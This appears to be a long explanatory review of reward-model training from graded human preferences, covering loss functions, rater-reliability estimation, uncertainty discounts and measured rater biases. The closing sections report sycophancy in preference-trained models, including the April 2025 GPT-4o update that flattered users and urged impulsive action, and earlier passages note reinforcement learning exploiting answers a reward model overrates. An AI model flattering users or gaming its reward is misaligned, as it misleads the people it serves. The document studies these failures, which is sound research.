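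A grade means something different in each loss. It represents preference strength when used as a margin or threshold, confidence or the share of people who would agree when used as a soft label, and importance when used as a multiplier. For pairs such as the two answers that differ only in a spelling mistake, a soft label of 0.75 for "slightly better" implies that one rater in four would prefer the misspelt answer. Ordinal regression can do better if raters use the grades consistently, because the learned thresholds can then lie far apart. With thresholds of 5, 10 and 15, a reward gap of 7.5 makes "slightly better" the most likely grade and a preference for B almost impossible. But the same thresholds apply to every pair, so they can't represent raters who are sure about spelling and unsure about drug doses.

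### Tests with human grades

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia had three to five people grade each pair of answers from "slightly better" to "much better". Their form had no option for a tie, because they wanted people to look closely at small differences. They averaged the three most similar grades for each pair, discarded the 10% of pairs on which even those grades differed widely, and left out another 22% whose average rounded to zero. A standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Some of that rise is automatic, because picking the three most similar grades would increase agreement even among people who graded at random.

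They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model, on the remaining pairs and tested it on RewardBench, whose 2,985 tasks measure how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The model scored 91.5 with either the plain or the margin loss, and 92.7 with the scaled loss. When they started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores rose to 92.7 with the plain loss, 93.0 with the margin loss and 93.7 with the scaled loss.

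The advantage did not clearly carry over to a finished system. Wang and colleagues trained a chat model with each loss, using direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way.

Afsharrad and colleagues returned to these losses in 2026 with smaller models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3, its 2025 successor, and tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a benchmark built around subtle errors and differences of style. Ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds had the best average in 7 of the 12 settings. The scaled loss was best in two, and the margin, soft-label and all-threshold losses in one each. Averaging their results over the three models and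 two datasets gives these accuracies:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordinal, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| All-threshold | 75.3% | 60.7% |

The symmetric ordinal method leads by 1.7 points on one benchmark and 1 point on the other. Afsharrad and colleagues trained each model once, with a single random seed, so it is hard to know how much of this lead would remain in a second run. The asymmetric version has only three more adjustable numbers than the symmetric one, in a model with billions, and it can learn symmetric thresholds if those fit best. Yet it scored more than 3 points lower on both benchmarks. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as support for the idea that people's preferences are symmetric, but if they were, the two versions should have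 learned similar thresholds and performed about equally well. Chance differences between training runs may account for much of the gap, and if so, they are larger than the symmetric method's lead of 1 to 1.7 points.

### Error counts and error margins

The main results don't include the plain loss, but Afsharrad and colleagues compare it separately with the symmetric ordinal loss, using Llama and HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the model trained with the plain loss scored the worse answer higher 433 times, by an average of 3.827. The model trained with the ordinal loss did so 282 times, by an average of 0.501. Afsharrad and colleagues describe the smaller margin as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors, which matters because reinforcement learning trains an AI system towards answers that the reward model badly overrates.

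The fall in the number of errors does not depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change any ranking, but it would make the average error margin ten times larger. Wang and colleagues note that Bradley-Terry rewards have no set range, and one of their models gave scores from −33.5 to about 2.7.

Both losses use the same logistic curve, so a gap of 3.8 corresponds to 98% confidence in the preferred answer under either loss, and a gap of 0.5 to 62%. This supports the comparison and suggests that the plain model was much too confident when it was wrong. However, the comparison is uneven because Afsharrad and colleagues also penalised the ordinal model for large thresholds, and the plain model has no thresholds to penalise. The penalty was necessary because, once the ordinal model has placed every training pair in the right interval, scaling up all rewards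 and thresholds by the same factor lowers the loss further, so nothing stops them from growing. In their experiments, the rewards kept growing without the penalty and settled within a few points of zero with it.

The smaller error margins may therefore come partly from the penalty rather than the grades. A developer could also shrink the plain model's margins by dividing all its scores by a constant. Dividing each model's average error margin by its typical score gap on correctly ranked pairs would remove the effect of scale.

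### Predicting the exact grade

Ordinal regression also predicts which grade a rater will give. On 448 HelpSteer2 test pairs, Afsharrad and colleagues' symmetric model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. On its training pairs, it predicted the exact grade 60.2% of the time. With HelpSteer3, it did better on unseen pairs, predicting the exact grade about 55% of the time and coming within one grade about 85% of the time.

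A model that always predicts a tie (a grade of zero) would match the average grade exactly on about 22% of pairs in the full HelpSteer2-Preference data and come within one grade on about 55%. If the test pairs have a similar mix of grades, the ordinal model beats this baseline by about 8 percentage points on exact matches and 17 points on predictions within one grade.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tried training the margin, scaled and soft-label models in the usual way and fitting the thresholds afterwards. The best exact score was 16.1% and the best score within one grade was 48.7%, both probably lower than always predicting a tie would achieve. Fitting thresholds afterwards failed here, but beating such a weak baseline adds little to the case for training the rewards and thresholds together.

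### Wrong grades

To test how wrong labels affect the method, Afsharrad and colleagues moved the grades of some HelpSteer2 training pairs one step up or down with equal probability. The symmetric model's RewardBench average was 84.3% after training on the original labels, 80.8% with three quarters of the grades moved, and 84.6% with all of them moved. Moving all the grades thus gave a score nearly 4 points higher than moving three quarters of them, which is further evidence that single runs vary a good deal.

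They call these errors systematic and suggest that the learned thresholds absorb them. But the shifts go both ways equally often, so they are noise and tend to cancel. A one-step shift can also turn "slightly better" into "better" or a tie, but it cannot turn a preference for A into one for B. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced grades with random ones, which can reverse a preference, accuracy fell to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half, and 53.2% with all of them. Guessing would score 50%.

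Thresholds could absorb some systematic errors. If every rater exaggerated by a grade, the learned thresholds would move closer to zero and the rewards could stay the same. If raters favoured whichever answer they read second, asymmetric thresholds could absorb that bias, as long as the data recorded the order of the answers. In this limited sense, the thresholds are a model of the raters that the learner updates during training. They cannot absorb a preference for longer answers, because the same thresholds apply to every pair, and the longer answer is A in some pairs and B in others.

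### Why finer grades could help

The statistical case for grades depends on an assumption that Liu and colleagues call "wisdom of the crowd". They assume that if we turn each grade into a number between 0 and 1, the average over raters equals the share of the population that prefers A. The name goes back to a competition that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

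Suppose that share is 80%. On a form with only A and B, 80% of raters choose A, which counts as 1, and 20% choose B, which counts as 0. If the form also allows a tie, worth 0.5, the assumption holds when 60% choose A and 40% choose the tie, because the average is again 0.8. The variance of a single label falls from 0.16 to 0.06. If the form also had a grade worth 0.8, every rater could choose it, and the variance would be zero. A model with unlimited data would learn the same thing from each form, but with limited data, finer grades give it less noisy labels. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, under their assumption, finer grades never increase, and can reduce, a standard measure of how easily a model fits chance patterns in its data.

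They tested the idea with simulated raters. A large reward model supplied the true share for each pair, and they drew labels that satisfied the assumption exactly. They trained two small models five times on each kind of label and scored them on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| With ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
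| The true share itself | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from allowing ties. On pairs similar to the training data, all the versions were within about half a point of each other. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of pairs fixed and varied the share that were ties. Including some ties improved accuracy on pairs like those in training, but the effect on RewardBench varied without a clear pattern. When every pair was a tie, the models learned nothing useful, since giving every answer the same score fits such data perfectly.

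These experiments confirm that less noisy labels help, but they do not test whether people grade as the assumption requires. As with stated confidence, the average grade may differ from the share of people who prefer the answer. If everyone grades an answer "slightly better", the average is 0.75, but the share is 100%. Liu and colleagues suggest changing the instructions so that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. The grades would then fit the assumption because raters would be predicting a vote, but they would no longer record how much better each rater found the answer.

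### Putting a price on the difference

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that developers need to know how strong preferences are. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B has slightly better style on two others. B wins two to one if we only count wins, but A is far better if the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2.

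Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that learns only from which answer is better can always pick the best model. Two developers might agree about the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most, so that one would choose model A and the other model B. Their comparisons are identical, so any method that learns only from them must return the same model to both, and one developer gets the wrong model. Whitfill and Slocum call such data ordinal, because it gives only an order. They recommend cardinal data, meaning numbers whose sizes can be compared across prompts.

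The proof treats each judgement as fixed and free of noise. It does not apply to the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that choices are noisy in a known way, so the size of the difference between two answers can be inferred from the share of votes each receives. Whitfill and Slocum reply that this share is a poor guide to importance, since nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, however little the mistake matters. Most datasets also contain only one judgement for each pair, so the share can't be measured.

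Grades partly solve this, but a rater may use "significantly better" for both a much funnier joke and safer medical advice. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, though nobody actually paid. A reward model can learn from a stated amount w by minimising (d − w)², where d is the better answer's reward minus the worse one's. This moves d towards w. Five people gave more than 25,000 such judgements and reported that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer. Because some people name larger sums in general, the researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation.

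Their first experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could also say which model they preferred overall. A method trained on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary direct preference optimisation, though the two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. This is the most direct support for their argument, because it compares each method with people's judgements of whole models.

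In the second experiment, a reward model stood in for the human raters and gave more precise judgements than real people do. Training a 7-billion-parameter language model on the exact differences between the reward model's scores, rather than only on which answers it preferred, raised the average score of the language model's answers. The gain over the starting model, measured by the same reward model, was 50% larger.

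Results were weaker with amounts stated by people and a full training run. The cardinal method chose the answer people preferred in 51.6% of unseen pairs and the ordinary method in 51.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Weighting each pair by its stated amount raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. The ordinary method did better on pairs that differed mainly in style (66.7% against 55.6%). On Arena-Hard, the cardinal method won 5.9% of its contests against GPT-4 and the ordinary method 3.8%. These results fit the argument that amounts direct training towards important differences, but both models were too close to guessing to be good evidence of how well this would work in practice.

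An amount of money doesn't record how sure the rater is either. A rater who can't tell which advice about drug doses is safe might name only a small sum.

### Using uncertainty when training the system

All the losses so far affect how the reward model learns. When developers use the reward model to train another system, they also face uncertainty about how well it predicts raters' choices. Raters' doubt may remain however much data developers collect, because some pairs are close or hard to judge. Uncertainty about the reward model's predictions should shrink as it trains on more comparisons of a similar kind.

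*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each answer a probability for every rating on a scale instead of a single score. The chance that answer A beats answer B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's probabilities is higher than one drawn from B's. The model can distinguish an answer that is equally likely to deserve a 1 or a 5 from one that certainly deserves a 3, even though both average 3. The paper presents a wide spread as a sign that the model is unsure, and two separate peaks as a sign that raters disagree.

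In practice, it would be hard to distinguish these using the spread alone. The paper also shows that its loss keeps moving the preferred answer's probabilities towards the highest rating and the rejected answer's towards the lowest. The spread can therefore narrow because training continues, even if raters were hesitant. An optional stage uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to keep each answer within part of the scale, but the loss still pushes probabilities towards the extremes of that part.

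A more direct way to measure a reward model's own uncertainty is to train several copies, each with a different random start or a different sample of the comparisons, and check how much their predictions differ. Suppose five copies estimate the chance that raters prefer A. For one pair they give 50%, 52%, 49%, 51% and 48%, and for another they give 95%, 10%, 80%, 15% and 50%. Both sets average 50%, but in the first the copies all predict that raters would be split about evenly, while in the second they haven't learned what raters would choose. Christiano and colleagues used this kind of disagreement in 2017 to decide which clips to show people next.

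Disagreement can also lower the reward during training:

reward used in training = average score − k × standard deviation of the scores

The developer chooses k. If five copies score an answer 6, 2, 7, 1 and 4, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 2.3, so with k at 1 the system receives 4 − 2.3 = 1.7. An answer that every copy scores at 3.5 receives the full 3.5, which is higher. The discount is useful because reinforcement learning searches for the highest-scoring answers, and in a large search these tend to include some that the reward model has overrated. Many of the overrated answers will be unlike anything in the comparisons, and copies are most likely to disagree on such answers.

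There is less reason to discount rewards for rater doubt. If raters were split between two answers, the reward model should already give them nearly equal scores, so a further discount would count the same doubt twice.

The discount does not correct for a bias that all the copies have learned. Every copy would learn to overrate length from the crowd where 70 of 100 raters always pick the longer answer. More votes from that crowd would make the copies agree more closely, which would shrink the discount without changing the error.

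## Can a learner work out how reliable each rater is?

A standard reward model gives a careless rater's choices the same weight as a careful rater's. Developers could weight them differently if they knew how often each rater was wrong, but they may have no answer key to check against. People who compile medical records have a similar problem, since several observers may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates using only the observers' answers.

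### The Dawid-Skene method

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each judge the same large set of comparisons. Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cleo 70%, and their mistakes are independent. The learner sees only their choices, and proceeds as follows:

1. It guesses the true answers, usually by majority vote.
2. It scores each rater against those guesses. Ana agrees with the majority on 89% of pairs, Ben on 85% and Cleo on 77%.
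3. It works out the answers again, treating the scores as accuracies. Ana's choice now counts as evidence of strength 0.89/0.11, or about 8.1, Ben's as 5.7 and Cleo's as 3.3. If Ben and Cleo prefer A and Ana prefers B, the odds on A are 5.7 × 3.3 / 8.1, a probability of 70%.
4. It scores the raters against these probabilities, so for that pair Ana gets 0.3 of a point and Ben and Cleo get 0.7 each. It then repeats steps 3 and 4 until the scores stop changing.

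| Round | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 85% | 77% |
| 2 | 88% | 82% | 72% |
| 3 | 88% | 82% | 71% |
| Final | 90% | 80% | 70% |

The first round overrates Ben and Cleo because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. With the final scores, Ben and Cleo have only a 51% probability of being right when Ana disagrees with both of them.

The method can do without an answer key because raters' agreement depends on their accuracy. If two raters with accuracies a and b make independent mistakes, then:

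2 × (share of pairs on which they agree) − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

Ana and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ana and Cleo on 66%, and Ben and Cleo on 62%. Only two sets of accuracies for Ana, Ben and Cleo produce those figures: 90%, 80% and 70%, or 10%, 20% and 30%. To choose between them, the learner has to assume that raters are right more often than wrong. Starting from majority vote builds in that assumption.

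The full method gives each rater a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, with an entry for each combination of true answer and given answer. Suppose a rater labels 30% of harmless answers as harmful but misses only 2% of the harmful ones. This rater is only about 3 times as likely to say "harmful" about a harmful answer as about a harmless one (98/30), but 35 times as likely to say "harmless" about a harmless answer as about a harmful one (70/2). The method can therefore correct one person's systematic bias, provided that the other raters don't share it.

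Statisticians call this kind of alternation the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that it can stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the estimates even though better ones exist. Dawid and Skene's description of it as "slow but sure" is therefore true only in a limited sense. A good starting guess reduces this risk. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) computes one from statistical patterns in the raters' answers and reports better results than with a random start.

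### A separate β for each rater

In comparisons, people make more mistakes when the two answers are close in quality. A reward model can represent this by giving each rater k a separate rationality parameter:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(β_k × [r(A) − r(B)])

When the rewards of two answers differ by 1, Ana, whose β is 3, picks the better answer 95% of the time, and Ben, whose β is 1, picks it 73% of the time. When the rewards differ by only 0.1, those rates fall to 57% and 52%. A learner can fit this model by alternating much as before, adjusting the rewards with the β values fixed and then the β values with the rewards fixed. If a rater's β falls to zero, their choices stop affecting the rewards.

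Since choices depend only on the product of β and the reward gap, doubling every rater's β and halving every reward would leave the predicted choices unchanged. The learner therefore has to fix the scale, for example by setting Ana's β to 1. It can still work out that Ana's β is three times Ben's, because they judged the same pair and the unknown gap cancels out of the ratio.

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this result in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* and test it in 100 simulations. They gave two artificial teachers β values of 0.01 and 1, estimated both from the teachers' choices, and rescaled the larger estimate to 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, which they call accurate. The typical error was therefore about 0.25, small enough to tell a nearly random teacher from a fairly reliable one but too large to measure a β of 0.01.

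A developer might also want a separate β for each kind of question, since a doctor may judge drug advice well and poetry badly. This brings back the problem of scale for every topic, because raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, not a medical answer with a poem. If choices about poetry are close to 50–50, raters may be judging carelessly or the poems may be about equally good. The learner can tell from the data that one rater judges poetry more reliably than another, but not how reliable raters are on poetry compared with medicine without further assumptions about the rewards.

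### Early experiments with unreliable teachers

Before researchers applied these ideas to language models, they tried them on small problems. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, studied trainers who praise or criticise a software agent's actions and sometimes do neither. Earlier methods assumed that a trainer praises only the best action. He and colleagues instead let the chance of praise fall gradually with distance from the action the trainer prefers:

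P(praise) = μ × exp(−distance² / 2s²)

With μ at 0.9 and s at 1, a trainer praises the preferred action 90% of the time, an action one step away 55% of the time, and one two steps away 12% of the time. The learner alternates between estimating the preferred action and estimating the trainer's habits. Silence from a trainer who usually praises good actions then suggests that the action was poor, while silence from one who rarely responds gives the learner little information. In one experiment, 40 people trained a virtual dog to catch rats by choosing among six points on each of four edges. They gave at most 15 rounds of feedback per edge. Each person trained the dog with three algorithms in random order, and He and colleagues report that theirs performed best.

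In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) asked which teacher a learner should consult when it already knows each teacher's β. Sometimes a less reliable teacher is the better choice. A teacher with a β of 4 picks the better option more than 99.9% of the time whether the reward gap is 2 or 3, so the learner can barely tell from the choices which gap is right. A teacher with a β of 1 picks the better option 88% of the time at a gap of 2 and 95% at a gap of 3. A learner should therefore consult reliable teachers first to find out which option is better, then less reliable ones to find out by how much.

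In simulations with 21 teachers whose β values ran from 0 to 4, choosing teachers this way gave more accurate rewards than always asking the most reliable one. The advantage depends on knowing how reliable each teacher is. Barnett and colleagues note that their model of teachers leaves out systematic bias.

Freedman and colleagues also accounted for the cost of asking raters. In their main example, a program recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, which kinds of paper are most relevant. Choosing which professor to ask worked better than asking one at random. It also beat learning from a fixed batch of answers, but that comparison was uneven because the fixed-batch method asked only the professor with a β of 0.01. Even when two kinds of paper differ the most in relevance, that professor picks the more relevant one just 52% of the time.

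These teachers were all simulated, and the program stored rewards in a small table instead of a neural network. In their 2026 revision of the paper, Freedman and colleagues still describe almost all deployed systems as assuming a single teacher with fixed noise.

### Reliability as a function of context

Estimating β separately for every rater takes many judgements from each of them. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, instead predict β from facts about the rater, so the learner can pool what it learns about similar people:

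β(x) = x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + …

Each x is 1 if a fact, such as an age group, applies and 0 if it doesn't. The learner estimates the weights γ, except the first, which is fixed at 1 to set the scale.

They applied the method to PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people across 75 countries rated language models' answers. They turned the ratings from the first exchange of each conversation into 42,306 comparisons. Their reward function was a weighted sum of 2,048 features taken from a small language model. Relative to a baseline group, β was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64, 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, and 0.08 lower for people unsure whether they had used one directly. Fluent English raised it by only 0.009. The confidence intervals for all these effects exclude zero.

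Those intervals are probably too narrow. The calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but each person contributed about 28, and one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. β also may not measure reliability here. The model gives everyone the same reward function, so a group with unusual tastes looks unreliable. If people aged 55 to 64 agree more closely with the fitted rewards, their β will be higher even if they are no more careful than anyone else. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of this kind could lead a system to consult some groups less often and miss what they know.

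The method also puts a confidence interval around each answer's reward. For a 95% interval, the lower end is:

lower bound = estimated reward − 1.96 × standard error

Liu and colleagues used the intervals to compare two language models' answers to 805 prompts, counting a pair as a tie when the interval for the difference in reward included zero. Two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, with an interval from −1.138 to 1.183, so they tied. Two answers to a request for a Bloody Mary recipe scored 1.445 and −0.101, with an interval from 0.384 to 2.708. The winning answer was a recipe with tequila instead of vodka, and the losing answer drifted into unrelated messages. Over all 805 prompts, one model had only six more wins than the other. The researchers present the comparison to illustrate the method, not to judge the models.

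They then used the lower bound to choose among several answers to the same prompt. The usual approach, best-of-N sampling, generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. The cautious version keeps the one with the highest lower bound, which penalises answers whose reward is uncertain. A separate, larger reward model judged the chosen answers:

| Answers to choose from | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
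|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Caution improved the score at every size, by between 0.7% and 2.2%. With three other variants of best-of-N sampling included, it scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. However, both columns fall by about 50 points between 40 and 128 answers. More answers to choose from should not make the choice worse if the reward model is accurate. The decline suggests that larger sets contain more answers that the reward model overrates, and that the lower bound doesn't catch most of them.

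This experiment is better evidence for caution than for modelling the raters. Both columns use the same reward model, fitted with a β that depends on the rater, so the table can't show whether setting β to 1 for every rater would have done worse. The scores come from another reward model, so they would not reveal a bias that both models share.

### Raters whose judgement changes

A rater's judgement may change during the day, and a profile of age and education would not reflect that. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, whose hypothesis about stress came up earlier, propose audit tests to detect such changes but report no data.

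One of its five predictions is that raters increasingly prefer unconditional reassurance as they see more distressing material. Testing this requires records of individual raters that only companies hold. Outsiders could look for indirect signs in preference data, such as choices that drift during a session or shift across many raters at once when a company changes its instructions. They could also test finished models with a proposed set of 200 prompts, a quarter of them about grief, abuse or other trauma and another quarter neutral. A planned pilot would run these prompts on three successive training stages of one open model to check whether the measurements are reliable, but it would not show whether raters' stress caused any difference.

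Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also use illustrative figures to show how much strain could distort the results. If 20% of judgements come from raters under strain, and strain raises their chance of picking the more reassuring answer by 15 percentage points, the average chance across all judgements rises by 3 points, however many raters there are. If raters work in groups of 200 under shared conditions, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters give an estimate only as precise as 48 independent raters would. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters. They add that checks based on agreement would not remove the bias, because raters under the same strain tend to agree.

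### When raters share a bias

The Dawid-Skene method can go badly wrong when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose now that Ana and Ben always prefer the longer answer, and Cleo is always right. The longer answer is worse in 40 of 100 pairs. The majority always picks the longer answer, so step 2 estimates Ana's and Ben's accuracy at 100% each and Cleo's at 60%. Their true accuracies are 60%, 60% and 100%. Later rounds change nothing, because raters with an estimated accuracy of 100% always outweigh Cleo.

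A better starting guess does not solve this. If we start with Cleo at 99% and the others at 60%, each round lowers Cleo's score and raises theirs, until the method reaches the same wrong result. The method fails because it assumes that raters make errors independently, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies as the key assumption of the Dawid-Skene model. Two independent raters who are each right 60% of the time would disagree on about 48 of the 100 pairs, but Ana and Ben never disagree. If errors were independent, the recorded choices would be about 10²⁹ times more probable if Ana and Ben are perfect and Cleo is mediocre than if all three have their true accuracies. More judgements from the same three people would increase that ratio.

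A separate β for each rater fails in the same way. Once the reward model favours length, Ana and Ben get high β values because their choices fit its rewards, and Cleo gets a low one. A developer who removes the rater with the lowest agreement would remove Cleo, the only rater who is always right.

### Checking against verified answers

A common remedy is to mix in questions whose answers the developer has verified. Suppose the developer checks 20 of the 100 pairs, including 8 in which the longer answer is worse. Ana and Ben each get 12 right, and Cleo gets all 20.

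The outcome depends on how the learner uses these results. If it fixes the 20 verified answers and runs the method on all 100 pairs, starting from majority vote, the other 80 pairs largely determine the scores. These settle at 91% for Ana and Ben and 68% for Cleo, and the learner still picks the longer answer in every unchecked pair. If it scores the raters on the verified pairs alone, Cleo's choice outweighs the other two by about ten to one, even after allowing for the chance that 20 correct answers were partly luck.

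The verified questions must also include cases where the bias leads to the wrong choice. If the longer answer is better in all 20, Ana and Ben get perfect scores. Twenty questions are enough to separate raters as different as these, but distinguishing 80% accuracy from 75% would take several hundred per rater. For questions about tone or tact, the only available answer key may be experts' judgments, and experts could overrate length too.

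Without verified answers, the developer can at least stop counting Ana and Ben as independent, since they never disagree. Treating them as one rater removes the false majority, but it leaves two opinions that match on 60% of pairs and no way to tell which is right on the rest. Adding raters would help if their mistakes had different causes. A developer who already suspects a bias towards length can also lower β on pairs whose answers differ in length.

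Verified answers can help identify a possible cause of raters' shared errors. Ana and Ben make the same eight mistakes, choosing the longer answer each time. An overall accuracy of 60% would hide that pattern, so it is worth recording which questions each rater got wrong as well as how many.

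## Which systematic biases have been measured in human feedback?

To measure a bias, researchers need something to compare raters' judgements with. For factual errors, they can use the judgement of someone who has carefully checked the facts. When there is no right answer, they can ask the same person about the same item twice, or change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a question, and see whether the judgement changes. Sometimes a discrepancy is due to a flaw in the comparison rather than an error by the raters.

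### Length and confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects the errors people notice in it. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Instructions hidden from the raters told the models to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Paid raters then marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

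| Instruction to the model | Raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters reported about a third as many errors in authoritative answers as in cautious ones, but the researchers found errors in 24.6% of authoritative answers and 12.5% of cautious ones. The researchers' sample contained only 50 to 60 answers per instruction, so these rates represent roughly 14 and 6 wrong answers, too few to establish that authoritative answers were worse. But nothing in the sample suggests that they had only a third as many errors, as the raters reported. Complex language had no comparable effect on the raters.

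Another group of raters scored how assertive each answer was. These scores correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores. The correlation alone doesn't show that tone raises quality scores, since a good answer may also seem more assertive. Cautious answers received the lowest quality scores, but they also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, so they may have been less useful.

Hosking and colleagues plotted quality against length and found that raters also preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive. The comparison didn't hold content fixed, and some of the preference is surely legitimate, because a longer answer often contains more of what the user asked for. It becomes an error when a rater assumes from an answer's length that it contains information it doesn't. Developers can correct for length statistically, but they first have to decide how much of the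 preference to keep.

Preferring confident prose can also be legitimate, but these raters were answering a question about facts, and tone has no bearing on whether a statement is true. The experiment didn't record how sure the raters were. If an authoritative tone works by making false statements sound true, it would make raters more confident in their wrong judgments, and a learner that gave confident raters more weight would increase the bias.

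We shouldn't expect current models to make factual errors at the rates of these 2023 models. But the effect of tone depends on readers as well as models, and the 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still lists a confidence bias. Hosking and colleagues also found early signs that training can pass the bias on to models. At the same quality score, Meta's Llama 2, which had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), wrote more assertive answers than Command 52B, which had not. The two models also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

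### Errors that take time to find

Even without any instruction about tone, raters reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did. Their form included an instruction to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They received £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair, though they had to read both answers and check each for seven kinds of error.

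Raters' general impressions also affected their judgements of specific errors. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues paired some answers with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters gave the off-topic answer the lower quality score more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked it as having more factual errors and more self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the prompt. Asking about each kind of error separately therefore doesn't guarantee that raters will judge each one independently.

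Factual errors that raters reported had little influence on overall quality scores. Hosking and colleagues had one group of people report errors and another group score overall quality, then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on the overall scores would learn mainly to avoid refusals.

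Hosking and colleagues also cite two other studies from 2023 with similar findings. Chenglei Si and colleagues found that people rely too much on a language model's explanations when these are convincing but wrong. Samia Kabir and colleagues found that people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human answers 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Those percentages don't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer, since people could have chosen ChatGPT only when its answer was among the 48% without errors.

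A rater who prefers a false answer because they believe it is true would presumably change their preference after learning the facts. Asking raters how confident they are could reveal some of these mistakes, because raters often know that they haven't checked, but it would miss the cases where the answer convinced them. Disagreement between raters helps only a little more. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between raters was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. A developer could tell from these figures that facts are harder to judge, but still couldn't find the false statements that every rater had missed.

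### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favour answers that agree with them. AI researchers call a system sycophantic if it flatters people or tells them what they want to hear. According to Hosking and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that optimising a model for human preferences can make it more sycophantic and less truthful.

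The best-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released the update on 24 and 25 April and had concluded by 27 April that the model was too eager to please. As well as flattering users, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

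The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, likely amplified the shift. OpenAI doesn't give the weight of the thumbs data in training or report results from training the same model without it, so how much the data contributed is unknown.

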